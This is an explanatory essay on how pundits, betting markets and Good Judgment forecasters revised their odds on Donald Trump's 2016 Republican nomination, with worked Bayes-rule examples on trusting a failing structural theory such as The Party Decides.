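# How forecasters revise their beliefs when a trusted theory fails: the 2016 Republican nomination and AI surprises

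## What was the theory that failed in 2016, and why did forecasters trust it?

Probability theory gives forecasters exact rules for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The rules are hard to apply when the evidence contradicts a theory that has worked for decades, because the forecaster has to judge whether the case is an exception or the theory no longer holds. The 2016 Republican presidential nomination is a well-documented example. Most American political analysts relied on a theory from political science that party insiders settle on a nominee before anyone votes, and voters mostly follow. They therefore gave Donald Trump, a real-estate developer and television host who had never held public office, almost no chance, but he won the nomination. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because they also rely on patterns that have held for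 some years, and jumps in capability have broken several of them.

Trump announced his candidacy on June 16, 2015. In *Why Trump*, the political scientist William Mayer (2015) traced Trump's standing in the RealClearPolitics average of national polls. Trump took the lead on July 20 with 17 percent of Republicans and had 24 percent by August 6 and 30 percent around the start of September. He slipped by several points that month, then began to climb again in mid-November. On December 31 he had 36 percent, and his nearest rival, Senator Ted Cruz, had 19.

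Despite those polls, experts gave Trump very little chance of winning the nomination. FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site edited by the statistician Nate Silver, at first put his chances at 2 percent, according to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*, though Silver later remembered the figure as 5 percent, The Washington Times (2016) reported. In late July 2015 the Cook Political Report, a newsletter on American elections, could find few if any experienced Republican professionals or political reporters who thought Trump could win. Hans Noel, a co-author of the theory, reprinted in his lecture slides *The Party Decides* his post from July 16, 2015, which gave Trump "literally no chance of winning." The odds rose over the following months. They started so low because of what political scientists believed they had learned about nominations since the 1970s.

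### How the parties choose a nominee

An American party formally names its presidential candidate at a national convention, where delegates from the states vote. Until 1968, party leaders controlled most of those delegates. Local officials picked them in a series of closed meetings, or a governor or big-city mayor picked them alone. A minority of states held primaries (public elections among a party's voters), but often left their delegates free to vote for any candidate. Kamarck's *The Good Old Days?* (2018) describes the case of Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee senator famous for his televised hearings on organized crime. In 1952 he won twelve of the fifteen Democratic primaries and more than 3 million votes, against about 78,000 for Adlai Stevenson. Party bosses disliked Kefauver, and the convention nominated Stevenson.

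That system lost its legitimacy in 1968, when Vice President Hubert Humphrey won the Democratic nomination without entering a primary. Opponents of the Vietnam War, who had campaigned in the primaries all spring, protested inside and outside the convention hall. To calm them, party leaders promised a commission on the rules, which became the McGovern-Fraser Commission. Its reforms opened caucuses (local party meetings) to anyone who wished to be known as a Democrat, and many more states adopted primaries that bound their delegates. The Republican process soon resembled the Democratic one. Since 1972, voters have chosen most delegates in both parties.

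This is a structural break, or regime shift, meaning a lasting change in the process that produces the data, after which old patterns are misleading. Kefauver's defeat showed that primaries hardly mattered in 1952, but anyone who applied that lesson to 1972 would have been badly wrong. Experienced politicians made this mistake. *Political Parties in Rough Weather* (Cohen, Karol and colleagues, 2008) recounts that Humphrey sat out key primaries in both 1972 and 1976, hoping party leaders would nominate him anyway. Senator Henry Jackson, probably the strongest candidate of 1976, skipped Iowa and New Hampshire, the first two states to vote. The winners in those years, George McGovern and Jimmy Carter, had little standing with party officials. When the veteran Democrat Averell Harriman was told that Carter was about to be nominated, he protested that "none of my friends know him, either." McGovern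 and Carter won by competing for every delegate in every state.

The political scientist Nelson Polsby thought such winners would keep coming. In *Consequences of Party Reform* (1983), he described the old convention as an institution that forced consensus, because no faction could reach a majority of delegates alone and each had to settle for someone the others could accept. Primaries removed much of that pressure, since a faction could now back its own favorite in one state after another even if the rest of the party found him unacceptable. Candidates therefore had reason to mobilize a faction instead of building a coalition. Even Polsby's critics Cohen, Karol and colleagues, in *Party Versus Faction in the Reformed Presidential Nominating System* (2016), read his book as an explanation of why the reformed rules make outsiders like Trump likely. Forecasters in 2015 thus had a published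 theory that pointed toward a candidate like Trump, but few used it because the nominations of the 1980s and 1990s had contradicted it.

### The case that insiders still decide

*The Party Decides* (Cohen, Karol and colleagues, 2008) explained those nominations with a structural theory, an account of the stable forces behind an outcome, which people use to forecast future cases. A much simpler structural theory is that voters tire of a party after eight years in the White House. Mayer noted that parties in that position had lost the next election in seven of eight cases since 1952, and a forecaster can apply that rule to 2016 without knowing who is running.

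*The Party Decides* starts from a broad definition of a party, which includes officeholders and also interest groups, activists and donors, called policy demanders because they want particular things from government. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) explains why these people care so much about nominations. A group cannot easily tell whether a politician in office is working for its cause or only appearing to, so it does better to put a reliable friend in office from the start. It can choose among candidates before the nomination, when several ambitious people are competing for its money and volunteers. No single group can win alone, so the groups look for someone they can all trust.

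In the year or more before the Iowa caucuses, a period called the invisible primary, party members meet the candidates, compare notes, and gradually settle on a favorite. Public endorsements are the visible part of this process. They show other insiders who is acceptable, and they often bring a governor's organization, a union's phone bank or a network of donors, which a candidate needs to compete in fifty state contests in quick succession. Endorsements also influence ordinary voters. Because all the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, voters cannot rely on the party label, and most pay little attention, so they are open to cues from leaders they know.

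Karol, Noel and colleagues tested the theory in *Polls or Pols?* (2003) by searching newspapers, newsletters, wire reports and websites for every public endorsement made before the Iowa caucuses in the contested races from 1980 to 2000. They found roughly 300 to 400 per contest. Because Bill Clinton's support for Al Gore in 2000 counted for more than Michael Jordan's support for Bill Bradley, they sorted endorsers into categories and asked knowledgeable coders to rate the importance of each. The correlation between a candidate's weighted share of endorsements and the share of delegates he later won was .89, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between the last Gallup poll before Iowa and delegate share was .93.

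Those two numbers cannot show whether insiders or voters were the real cause, since in most years the same person led on both measures. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested whether early endorsements predicted later movement in the polls, or the reverse. They found both effects, but the effect of endorsements on polls was about three times as large as the reverse. Money hardly mattered once they controlled for endorsements and polls. The claim that insiders drive the process rests largely on this analysis, and in their article on the 2008 race they warned that "our data are fragile," because they had measured each variable at only two points in time.

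The theory's record was easy to remember. Of the nine contested nominations from 1980 to 2000, eight went to a candidate insiders had united behind. The exception was the Democratic race of 1988, which Michael Dukakis won with only a weak plurality of endorsements. By 2015 *The Party Decides* had a following far outside universities. Noel's slides quote *The Economist* calling it "the most influential political-science book in recent memory" and cite the journalist Ed Kilgore's complaint that political scientists treated it with a reverence normally due to scripture. Analysts had good reason to like it, because it offered a mechanism as well as a pattern and warned against getting excited about weekly polls, which had fooled journalists before.

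### A short record

Nine contests is a small number to base a law of politics on, and starting in 1980 makes the law look stronger. The authors justified that starting point by arguing that most candidates had not yet understood the new rules in 1972 and 1976, but that all of them had from 1980 on. The argument is plausible, but they made it after seeing how the contests came out. They also admitted, in an article published as the 2008 voting began, that the parties had been struggling since 2000. The table compares the nine contests with earlier and later ones, counting a success when the candidate with the most insider support won.

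| Period | Contested nominations | Successes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1976 | 3 | 1 | Gerald Ford held on in 1976; McGovern and Carter beat the insiders |
| 1980–2000 | 9 | 9 | Dukakis in 1988 is the weak case |
| 2004–2012 | 4 | 1 | Howard Dean (2004) and Hillary Clinton (2008) lost; the 2008 Republicans never united; Mitt Romney won in 2012 |

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a future success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the past record. After nine straight successes, it gives a 1 in 11 chance, about 9 percent, that the tenth insider favorite loses. Applied to all sixteen contests, it gives 1 in 3. Trump's own chance of winning must be smaller than either figure, because some other candidate could have beaten the favorite. Still, the record alone could not justify near-certainty that the insider favorite would win.

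The 2008 Republican race should have worried the theory's users more than it did. Writing days before the Iowa caucuses, Cohen and colleagues used John McCain as their main example. He was a war hero with early poll leads and plenty of money, but many party leaders detested him, and his campaign had sunk during 2007, just as the theory implied. McCain then won the nomination. Cohen and colleagues had also noticed that Republican officeholders were slow to endorse anyone. Twenty-eight of 30 Republican governors had endorsed someone by the 2000 Iowa caucuses, but only 8 of 22 had done so as the 2008 caucuses approached.

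They considered whether the 2004 and 2008 contests were "draws from a different political universe," which would have meant a second structural break. The likely cause, they thought, was that cable news, blogs and frequent televised debates had let candidates reach voters without the party's help. They decided to wait for one or two more contests and assume meanwhile that chance explained the difference, which was defensible with so little data. The next contested race, in 2012, seemed to support that assumption.

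### Front-runners who faded

Forecasters also learned from the 2012 race to ignore candidates who jumped to the top of the polls. During 2011 one Republican after another surged and collapsed. Herman Cain, a businessman who had never held elective office, led the national average from October 20 to November 10, then fell amid accusations of sexual harassment and infidelity. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, led in December and lost too. Sides and Vavreck (2012), in *Random, or Romney?*, explained the cycle as "discovery, scrutiny, and decline": a candidate does something newsworthy, coverage lifts him in the polls, and his support falls when reporters ask him the harder questions they ask front-runners. Romney, whom voters already knew from 2008, had no such spike, and by the end of 2011 he led in endorsements, money, polls and news coverage.

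Earlier races followed a similar pattern. Rudy Giuliani, the mayor of New York during the September 11 attacks, led the Republican polls for much of 2007 at about 30 percent, although his support for abortion rights made him unacceptable to religious conservatives. He had lost most of that lead before the first vote. Cohen and colleagues counted Ted Kennedy in 1980, Gary Hart in 1988, Jerry Brown in 1992 and Dean in 2004 as earlier poll leaders who lacked strong insider support. None won the nomination, though Hart and Brown had held large early leads. Bad luck played some part, because a sex scandal forced Hart out and the Iran hostage crisis rallied Democrats to President Carter against Kennedy.

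In July 2015, FiveThirtyEight reasonably compared Trump with Cain and with Michele Bachmann, another Republican whose support had briefly surged in 2011. Trump too was a celebrity with heavy coverage, few friends among party leaders and a lead of only 17 percent in a crowded field. Sam Wang, a mainly poll-based forecaster who criticized FiveThirtyEight's handling of the race, agreed in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that at that point Trump might have been "just another flash in the pan." The difficulty was knowing how long the comparison would hold. Later research that the Niskanen Center discussed before the 2024 campaign found that in 2016 media attention raised Trump's support in the polls but not that of his rivals, so the 2012 pattern was already a poor guide to the rest of the field.

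Mayer listed the leader in national polls in the December before each contested election year from 1980 to 2012. Seven of the thirteen leaders won the nomination. A forecaster who knows only that a candidate leads in December should therefore start with a probability of about 54 percent that the candidate will win. This is the prior, the probability given to a claim before the new evidence.

Now suppose the forecaster learns that the leader has at least 40 percent support. All seven winners had that much, and only one of the six losers did (Hillary Clinton, with 45 percent in 2007). The evidence is thus six times as probable if the candidate is going to win as it is if he is going to lose, and this number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, says to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

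prior odds 7 : 6, times a likelihood ratio of 6, gives posterior odds of 7 : 1.

The posterior is the probability after the evidence, here 7 in 8, or about 88 percent.

The same arithmetic goes wrong for weaker leaders. Five of the thirteen had 34 percent or less and all five lost, so the likelihood ratio and the posterior are both zero, whatever the prior. Five losses are enough to make a win unlikely but far too few to show that it is impossible, and "literally no chance" has the same flaw. Trump ended 2015 at 36 percent, above all five of those losing leaders and below every leader who had won. Mayer, who admitted that he had not seen Trump's rise coming, placed him in an undetermined middle ground.

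Forecasters judge such probabilities afterward with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Some tournaments add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.) When Trump won, a 5 percent forecast scored 0.95 squared, or 0.90, and a 25 percent forecast scored 0.56. Had he lost, they would have scored 0.0025 and 0.0625. A single result is weak evidence about which forecast was better. If a forecaster gives each of twenty such candidates a 5 percent chance and exactly one wins, no other single number used for all twenty would have scored better. Trump's victory therefore does not by itself prove that 5 percent was a bad forecast in July 2015. The same forecast in December, after Trump had led for five months, would be much harder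 to defend.

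## How did pundits, betting markets and trained forecasters change their odds on Trump?

Most commentators who dismissed Trump in 2015 never put a number on his chances, and few of those who did ever revised it. The best evidence with dates therefore comes from Silver's published estimates, daily betting on the nomination, and Good Judgment's public tournament on the election. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. In August 2015 bettors gave Trump better odds than Silver did, but they favored other candidates until mid-January. At least one highly trained forecaster gave Trump a 68 percent chance in November.

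### Pundits

In August 2015 FiveThirtyEight published estimates of Trump's chances of 0 percent, 2 percent and minus 10 percent, as The Intercept recounted after the race. The last was presumably a joke. The 2 percent estimate became associated with Silver. His 5 percent estimate is harder to date. A commenter in the forum thread *Architects for TRUMP* wrote on January 11, 2016, that Silver gave it in September and went back to 2 percent in October. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the commenter wrote only months after the events, and the drop fits Trump's September slip in the polls.

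In November Silver urged the media to "stop freaking out about Donald Trump's polls" and put the odds at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent," according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. By early January he had reached 12 or 13 percent, Morris reported. He did not declare that Trump would win until early May, after Cruz had quit. All these figures were Silver's personal judgments, not the output of a statistical model.

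In a December radio interview that WNYC Studios later rebroadcast, Silver gave one reason for discounting the polls. He said Trump had about 25 percent of the 25 percent of Americans who call themselves Republicans, which comes to 6 or 8 percent of the public, and that it is not hard to get that many people to tell a pollster almost anything. This is a fair reason to doubt Trump's popularity in the country at large, but it has little bearing on the nomination, because every Republican candidate's support shrinks in the same proportion when measured against the whole public.

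Commentators who said Trump would never be the nominee could only keep that view or reverse it, while someone who started at 2 percent could move to 5 and then to 12. A columnist wrote in Cook Political Report's *Long Trump Summer* that there was "approximately zero percent chance" of a Trump nomination. Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* predicted on September 25, 2015 that Rubio would win every Republican primary. On February 7, 2016, six days after Rubio came third in Iowa, Douthat wrote that Trump was "still not going to be the nominee."

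Some of these statements may not have been forecasts. In July 2015 the Republican strategist Rick Wilson called Trump's candidacy "almost over." IBTimes UK's *Just-world bias has twisted media coverage of the Donald Trump campaign* asks whether Wilson was making a prediction or trying to talk voters out of taking Trump seriously. Nobody can tell from the remark alone, so it is poor evidence of what odds Wilson would have accepted in a bet.

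At the end of 2015, The Week's *How Donald Trump schooled the political pundits* reported that most smart analysts still thought Trump's chances were tiny. Opinion shifted within a few weeks. Days before the Iowa caucuses on February 1, the University of Virginia Center for Politics newsletter said Republicans "could be on the verge of nominating Donald Trump." After the March 15 primaries, the same newsletter called him the clear leader, but not yet the overwhelming favorite.

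Sam Wang moved earlier than most. Late in 2015 a Princeton research center invited people on campus and in the town to name both parties' nominees by January 2. Wang reported in Princeton Election Consortium's *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls* that he won. He had sent a note with his entry saying there was a good chance he would be wrong. He later thanked the site's commenters, who had objected when he unintentionally cherry-picked evidence. He also held a looser version of the theory than most analysts. He wrote in the site's *The Second Phase of Realignment* that endorsements, money and experience probably matter until a party goes through a major upheaval, which he thought happened every 40 to 50 years, and that a Trump nomination could be such an upheaval.

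### Betting markets

On August 6, 2015, the online betting site Bovada offered odds of 7/1 on Trump, according to The Washington Times (2015). A winning $1 bet at those odds earns $7 in profit, so the bet breaks even if the candidate has a one in eight chance of winning, or 12.5 percent. The favorite, at 5/4 or 44 percent, was Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida whose father and brother had both been president. Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin, and Marco Rubio, a senator from Florida, were also ahead of Trump.

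These percentages are inflated because bookmakers build in a profit. Bovada's odds on just seven of the candidates imply probabilities that add up to about 112 percent. Scaling them down to total 100 percent gives Trump about 11 percent, and including the other candidates would lower that slightly. His chance was still more than five times Silver's figure for the same month.

On exchanges such as Betfair and PredictIt, customers trade with one another instead of with a bookmaker. A contract pays $1 if the candidate wins, so a price of 34 cents implies a chance of roughly 34 percent. Schneider (2015) explains in *Electability of 2016 Presidential Candidates as Implied by Betting Markets* that this number is approximate because the price at which a customer can bet on a candidate is higher than the price at which he can bet against, and the true consensus lies somewhere between. PredictWise,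 a site run partly by the economist David Rothschild, combined several exchanges. It took the midpoint of the two prices, corrected for known distortions near 0 and 100 percent, and scaled the candidates' chances to add up to 100 percent.

Trump's odds had already shortened sharply by the summer. In February 2015, four months before he announced, Betfair bettors could back him at 339/1, an implied chance of 0.3 percent, according to SBC News. WTVR's *Why gamblers are betting against a Donald Trump White House* (2015) reported that by September 11 the Irish bookmaker Paddy Power offered 7/2 on Trump, which implies 22 percent before any scaling, against 38 percent for Bush. A CNN poll that week had Trump at 32 percent of Republicans and Bush in single digits.

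Bettors knew about the polls and chose to discount them. Roll Call's *Predictive Markets Still Bullish on Bush* (2015) reported that Bush was 20 points ahead of Trump on PredictWise on September 16. Michael Burleson, a software engineer who had put $750 into PredictIt, told the paper that he paid little attention to polls and looked at endorsements. Rothschild pointed to the 2012 race, in which the lead in Republican polls changed hands at least 11 times while traders stayed with Romney. PredictIt's chief executive, John Aristotle Phillips, told The Daily Dot that when a market departs from polls or expert opinion, the market turns out to be right. Because these people had learned the same lessons from the same few races as the political scientists, much of the betting rested on the theory and was a poor independent check on it.

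One exchange, Pivit, had Trump in front on September 11, with 20 percent to Bush's 17. Pivit, which ran CNN's political prediction market, combined its customers' trades with polls and news, which may explain the difference. But John McNamara, its director of liquidity, said that Trump's odds were still far lower than his poll lead would normally produce, because customers allowed for the chance that he would say something ruinous.

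Bush's price fell sharply in October, and the money went to Rubio. By October 24, Betfair's traders had Rubio at 29 percent and Bush at 20, and PredictIt's had them at 40 and 24, according to a news report reproduced in Hot Air's *Betting markets now call Marco Rubio the favorite for the GOP nomination* (2015). PredictIt's prices were too high for every candidate. The report described the change partly as a rebalancing between two establishment candidates. Bettors had noticed that Bush was failing, but they still expected the nominee to be someone party insiders accepted, so they moved to the next candidate whom insiders might accept.

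Trump became Betfair's favorite for the first time on January 13, 2016, less than three weeks before the Iowa caucuses. The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite* gives his chance as 34 percent, with Rubio at 31 and Cruz at 22. Trump led the national polls by 17 points that day. By the eve of the caucuses, his chance had risen to 50 percent, with Rubio at 32, according to The Conversation's *What betting markets are saying about the US election*.

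Cruz won Iowa, Trump came second, and Rubio finished a close third. Overnight Rubio rose to 53 percent and Trump fell to 26. The political scientist Thomas Wood put Trump's fall at more than 30 points, and the exact size depends on which bookmakers and which hours one compares. It looks like panic, but a simple check shows that it need not have been. Before an event, a consistent bettor's probability must equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. Traders had given Trump a little under a two-in-three chance of winning Iowa, say 64 percent. If they would put his chance of the nomination at 26 percent after a loss, then

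0.50 = 0.64 × (chance after a win) + 0.36 × 0.26,

and the chance after a win comes to about 63 percent. Those are sensible numbers for a contest that many people saw as the first real test of Trump's polls. The size of the fall is therefore not enough to show that bettors overreacted.

Trump's price in the betting markets recovered after he won New Hampshire on February 9. By February 24, after he won Nevada, a PredictIt contract on him cost 72 cents and several British bookmakers offered odds of 1/2, which imply a 67 percent chance (Reuters, *Online bettors see Donald Trump as odds-on Republican nominee*, 2016). A day later, Betfair's prices implied a 71 percent chance, while Trump averaged 33.2 percent in national polls (Chris Morris, *Here's Who Professional Gamblers Are Betting Will Become President*, 2016).

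From then on, the main question was whether Trump would win a majority of delegates. On March 15 he won Florida but lost Ohio to its governor, John Kasich, and his chance of nomination on PredictWise rose from 74 to 80 percent. Kasich's fell from 11 to 8 percent, even though he had won Ohio. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, explained that Kasich could win only if no candidate had a majority on the convention's first ballot, which traders now thought less likely. They gave Trump a 64 percent chance of winning on the first ballot and a 16 percent chance of winning on a later one. In early May, when his last rivals withdrew, Betfair's price implied a 96 percent chance that he would be the nominee.

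### Polls against prices

*Do betting markets outperform election polls?* (Wood, 2016) compares national polling averages with the prices of 18 overseas bookmakers for 2016, and with prices on Intrade, a prediction market that has since closed, for earlier years. If bettors know something that polls miss, the eventual winner should pull away sooner in the prices than in the polls. Among the five most recent competitive nominations, Wood found this only in the 2012 Republican race. In 2016, Trump led the polls for months while the bookmakers favored first Bush and then Rubio.

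He then measured how closely each source matched the results, using R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line fit accounts for. The contests were both parties' 2016 primaries, the 2012 Republican primaries, and the 2008 Iowa caucuses and New Hampshire primaries. Polls scored 0.57, nearly the same as betting markets at 0.61. But from 200 to 100 days before the first primary, the polls did significantly better.

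For the 2016 race that period runs from about the middle of July to late October 2015. Trump led the national polls for nearly all of it, while Bush remained the bettors' favorite until October. With so few contests in the sample, the Trump race alone could account for much of the polls' advantage. R-squared also does not measure whether a price is a good probability. It can be high for any number that lines up with the results after rescaling, including a poll share, which is not a probability. A candidate with the support of 36 percent of Republicans may have a much higher or lower chance of winning than 36 percent. Wood's comparison is good evidence that bettors gave the polls too little weight in 2015, but much weaker evidence that polls beat markets in general.

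The blogger Daniel Bier defended the markets, arguing that American rules kept stakes on political bets so small that nobody had much reason to correct a bad price, and that a few traders who read the same stories and tweets had come to share one outlook. Wood replied that large foreign bookmakers, which face no such limits, had set nearly the same odds, with a correlation above 0.9 between foreign and domestic prices. This rules out American regulation as the cause of the mistake but not the shared outlook, because bettors in London could read the same American analysts, which would also produce a high correlation. Betting abroad was also small. Schneider noted in September 2015 that Betfair, the world's largest betting exchange, had handled only a little over $1 million on the entire 2016 election.

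### The forecasting tournament

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers that won a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They called roughly the top 2 percent of their forecasters superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that followed, opened a public website where anyone can enter probabilities and receive a score. In January 2016 the company and the Monkey Cage, a political science blog at *The Washington Post*, started a tournament on that year's elections. The tournament eventually had 29 questions. The announcement, Good Authority's *Think you can predict the election?*, invited readers to measure themselves against the polls and the pundits. Most entrants were therefore members of the public, and their combined forecast is not the same as the superforecasters'.

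Good Judgment Open's question *Who will win the Republican Party nomination for the US presidential election?* (2015) opened on November 17, 2015, and drew 10,612 forecasts from 3,092 people. The results table gives the crowd's final forecast, 100 percent for Trump, but has no figures for November or December, when a high forecast would have been informative.

The crowd's forecasts for Iowa are more informative. Good Judgment Open's *Which Republican presidential candidate will win the Iowa caucuses on 1 February?* (2016) closed early on the morning of the vote, with the crowd giving Trump a 49 percent chance, Cruz 34 and Rubio 12. An older question, Good Judgment Open's *Will Donald Trump win Iowa's Republican caucus?* (2015), ended with Trump at only 30 percent, but it stayed open until ten in the evening Eastern time, when officials were already counting votes. The 49 percent is therefore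 the fair number to use, and it was closer to the truth than the bettors' figure of nearly two in three.

A month later the crowd was more doubtful than the bettors, this time wrongly. In a post now hosted by Good Authority, the political scientist John Sides reported on 350 people who had forecast both the Super Tuesday primaries on March 1 and the nomination. Their median forecast gave Trump an 85 percent chance of winning the most delegates that day but only a 60 percent chance of becoming the nominee. Prediction markets gave him an 81 percent chance of the nomination. Part of the gap came from the crowd's median forecast of a 15 percent chance that no candidate would win on the first ballot. Old forecasts may also have contributed, since Sides counted any entered since February 11, which was before Trump's win in Nevada. By March 15 the crowd had reached 70 percent and the bettors had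 slipped, so the two nearly agreed.

That day's post, Good Authority's *Forecasters predict Trump in Fla., Kasich in Ohio* (2016), also includes the superforecasters' odds, which Good Judgment shared with Sides but did not publish. The superforecasters gave Trump a 90 percent chance in Florida, 75 in Illinois, 70 in North Carolina, 60 in Missouri and 33 in Ohio. Trump won the first four and lost Ohio. Their five forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.086. PredictWise's odds from the day before score 0.078, assuming Trump gets all of the Ohio probability that bettors did not give Kasich, so the two groups did about equally well.

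The superforecasters gave more accurate odds on the convention, where Trump won on the first ballot in July. They had put a 16 percent chance on nobody winning on the first ballot, compared with 26 percent for the tournament crowd and 42 percent for bettors. The crowd had also moved in the wrong direction, from about 16 percent in January to about 32 percent in the latest daily figures.

### Jean-Pierre Beugoms and the claim of early foresight

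The best evidence that a trained forecaster expected Trump's nomination early is the forecast of Jean-Pierre Beugoms, a military historian who joined the Good Judgment Project in 2011 and became one of its first superforecasters. On November 18, 2015, a day after the nomination question opened, he gave Trump a 68 percent chance, according to IBTimes UK, whose columnist was competing in the same tournament. Bettors favored Rubio at the time.

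In Penn Today's *Penn-trained 'Superforecasters' Outpredict Pundits in 2016 Elections*, Beugoms said he listed the reasons pundits and professional forecasters gave for why Trump could not win, and tested each one. He found that some were wrong, others were true but incomplete, and none ruled Trump out. The claim that Trump's lead was like Herman Cain's can be tested in the same way, and by the autumn it was no longer true. Cain led the national average for three weeks, while Trump had led for most of four months. Trump's support also reached across more of the party, according to IBTimes UK.

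In an interview with Good Judgment, Beugoms recalled that nearly every pundit wrote off President Clinton's chances of reelection after the Republicans took Congress in 1994. Beugoms found a book by Allan Lichtman with a system for predicting presidential elections without polls, and concluded from it that Clinton was much stronger than the pundits thought. From then on he kept records of pundits' forecasts beside his own. He had no objection to structural theories, and one of them had given him his first success. He advised looking for assumptions with weak evidence behind them, since a forecaster who finds one has a chance to beat the crowd.

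Beugoms's 68 percent is one forecast among thousands, and people repeat it because Trump won. Even if everybody had been guessing in November, someone in a crowd that size would probably have given Trump a high chance. But luck is a less satisfying explanation because Beugoms had earned his standing on other questions years earlier and gave reasons for his forecast at the time. His method did not make him right about everything that year. He told Penn Today during the 2016 campaign that Hillary Clinton had an 80 percent chance of becoming president.

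Penn Today reports that superforecasters "collectively predicted" Trump's longevity and dominance in the primaries, but it gives no dates or probabilities, and the article came out when the primaries were already under way. The group figures that Sides reported date from the middle of March, when bettors also had Trump at 74 percent. Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016) found Good Judgment slightly ahead of the markets and the statistical models, but it scored only forecasts of the general election in November. The evidence thus suggests that one superforecaster foresaw Trump's rise early and that the group forecast competently in March, but it does not show whether the group as a whole was ahead of the bettors in the autumn of 2015.

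### The three paths side by side

| Date | Pundits | Bettors | Good Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Silver 2% | About 11% (Bovada); Bush favorite | – |
| September 2015 | Silver about 5% | 20% (Pivit) to 22% (Paddy Power, unscaled); Bush favorite on most sites | – |
| October 24, 2015 | Silver reportedly back at 2% | Below 29% (Betfair); Rubio favorite | – |
| November 2015 | Silver "considerably" under 20% | Rubio favorite | Beugoms 68% |
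| Early to mid-January 2016 | Silver 12 or 13% | 34% (Betfair, January 13); Trump favorite | – |
| Eve of Iowa | Center for Politics: could be "on the verge" | 50% | – |
| After Iowa | Douthat: "still not going to be the nominee" | 26%; Rubio favorite | – |
| February 24–25 | – | 71 to 72% | – |
| March 1 | – | 81% | Crowd 60% |
| March 15 | Center for Politics: clear leader | 74%, then 80% | Crowd 70% |
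| Early May | Silver: Trump will win | 96% | – |

Bayes' rule works on odds, so the natural measure of how far someone moved is the factor by which he multiplied his odds. Between August and early January, Silver went from 2 percent (odds of 1 to 49) to about 12.5 percent (1 to 7), a sevenfold increase in odds. Bettors went from about 11 percent to 34 percent, roughly a fourfold increase. The comparison is rough because it uses Bovada's odds for August and Betfair's for January, but it suggests that Silver revised his opinion more than the bettors did and ended far below them because he started much lower. If he had started at the bettors' 11 percent and made the same sevenfold revision, he would have had Trump at about 47 percent before anyone voted.

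## How fast should the odds have moved?

Judging Silver's forecasts fairly requires knowing what a sensible starting figure would have been and how far nearly six months of polls should have raised it. A forecaster can calculate both with Bayes' rule once he has written down how much he trusts the theory. The calculation below uses invented numbers, chosen to suit someone who admired *The Party Decides* in the summer of 2015. It is useful for showing how the answer changes with those numbers.

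### A worked example

Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 that the theory holds for the 2016 race. If it holds, Trump has a 0.02 chance of the nomination. If the theory is wrong, he has a 0.35 chance, because he leads the polls and insiders cannot stop him. The forecast is the average of those chances, weighted by how probable each case is:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.018 + 0.035 = 0.053.

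The forecast is 5.3 percent, and two thirds of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the theory is wrong. A forecaster who spent the summer studying whether governors might warm to Trump was refining only the remaining third.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same formula to catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. When a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The correction matters only when the original estimate is very low, and most when it is zero. Noel's "literally no chance" could have been true only if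 his theory held.

More doubt about an argument could in principle lower a probability as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues note that when an estimate is close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. They also separate three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be inadequate, the forecaster may apply it badly, or he may make an arithmetic mistake. If there is a 95 percent chance that the nomination theory is adequate and a 95 percent chance that the forecaster has applied it properly, the chance of both is about 90 percent, so 0.9 is not too pessimistic. A second, independent argument would reduce the risk of error, but forecasters in 2015 had little independent support because many bettors relied on the same theory.

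By early January Trump has led for nearly six months, and Republican insiders have not agreed on anyone. Suppose this is five times as likely if the theory is wrong as if it holds. The odds in favor of the theory then fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 5, which lowers trust in it from 90 to 64 percent. Trump is also closer to the nomination, so his chances improve in both cases. Say they are now 0.05 if the theory holds and 0.6 if it does not.

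The 0.6 has a little historical support. A New Year's post from the Princeton Election Consortium listed how past candidates stood in the polls shortly before voting began. From 2000 to 2012, three candidates led nationally by about 20 points or more. Gore and George W. Bush won their nominations and Hillary Clinton lost hers, and Laplace's rule turns two successes in three into 0.6. The new forecast is

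0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.6 = about 0.25.

That is roughly twice what Silver was saying at the time and somewhat below the bettors' 34 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for a forecaster who was 99 percent sure of the theory and for one who was only two thirds sure, the figure Laplace's rule gives for all sixteen contests since 1972.

| Trust in the theory, July | Forecast, July | Trust in the theory, January | Forecast, January | Odds on Trump multiplied by |
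|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3% | 95% | 8% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 5.3% | 64% | 25% | 5.8 |
| 67% | 13% | 29% | 44% | 5.3 |

All three forecasters saw the same polls and gave them the same weight. The one who was 99 percent sure of the theory moved least and ended far behind the others, though he applied Bayes' rule correctly. To reach 25 percent, he would have needed evidence 55 times as probable if the theory was wrong as if it was right, instead of five times.

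In this example, discounting the polls slows revision less than overconfidence in the theory does. If the 90 percent forecaster thinks Trump's long lead is only twice as probable when the theory is wrong as when it is right, he reaches 15 percent. If he thinks the lead has no bearing on whether the theory is right, but accepts that Trump's chances have improved either way, he still reaches 10.5 percent. He ends up below the near-certain believer only if he ignores the polls completely and stays at 5.3 percent.

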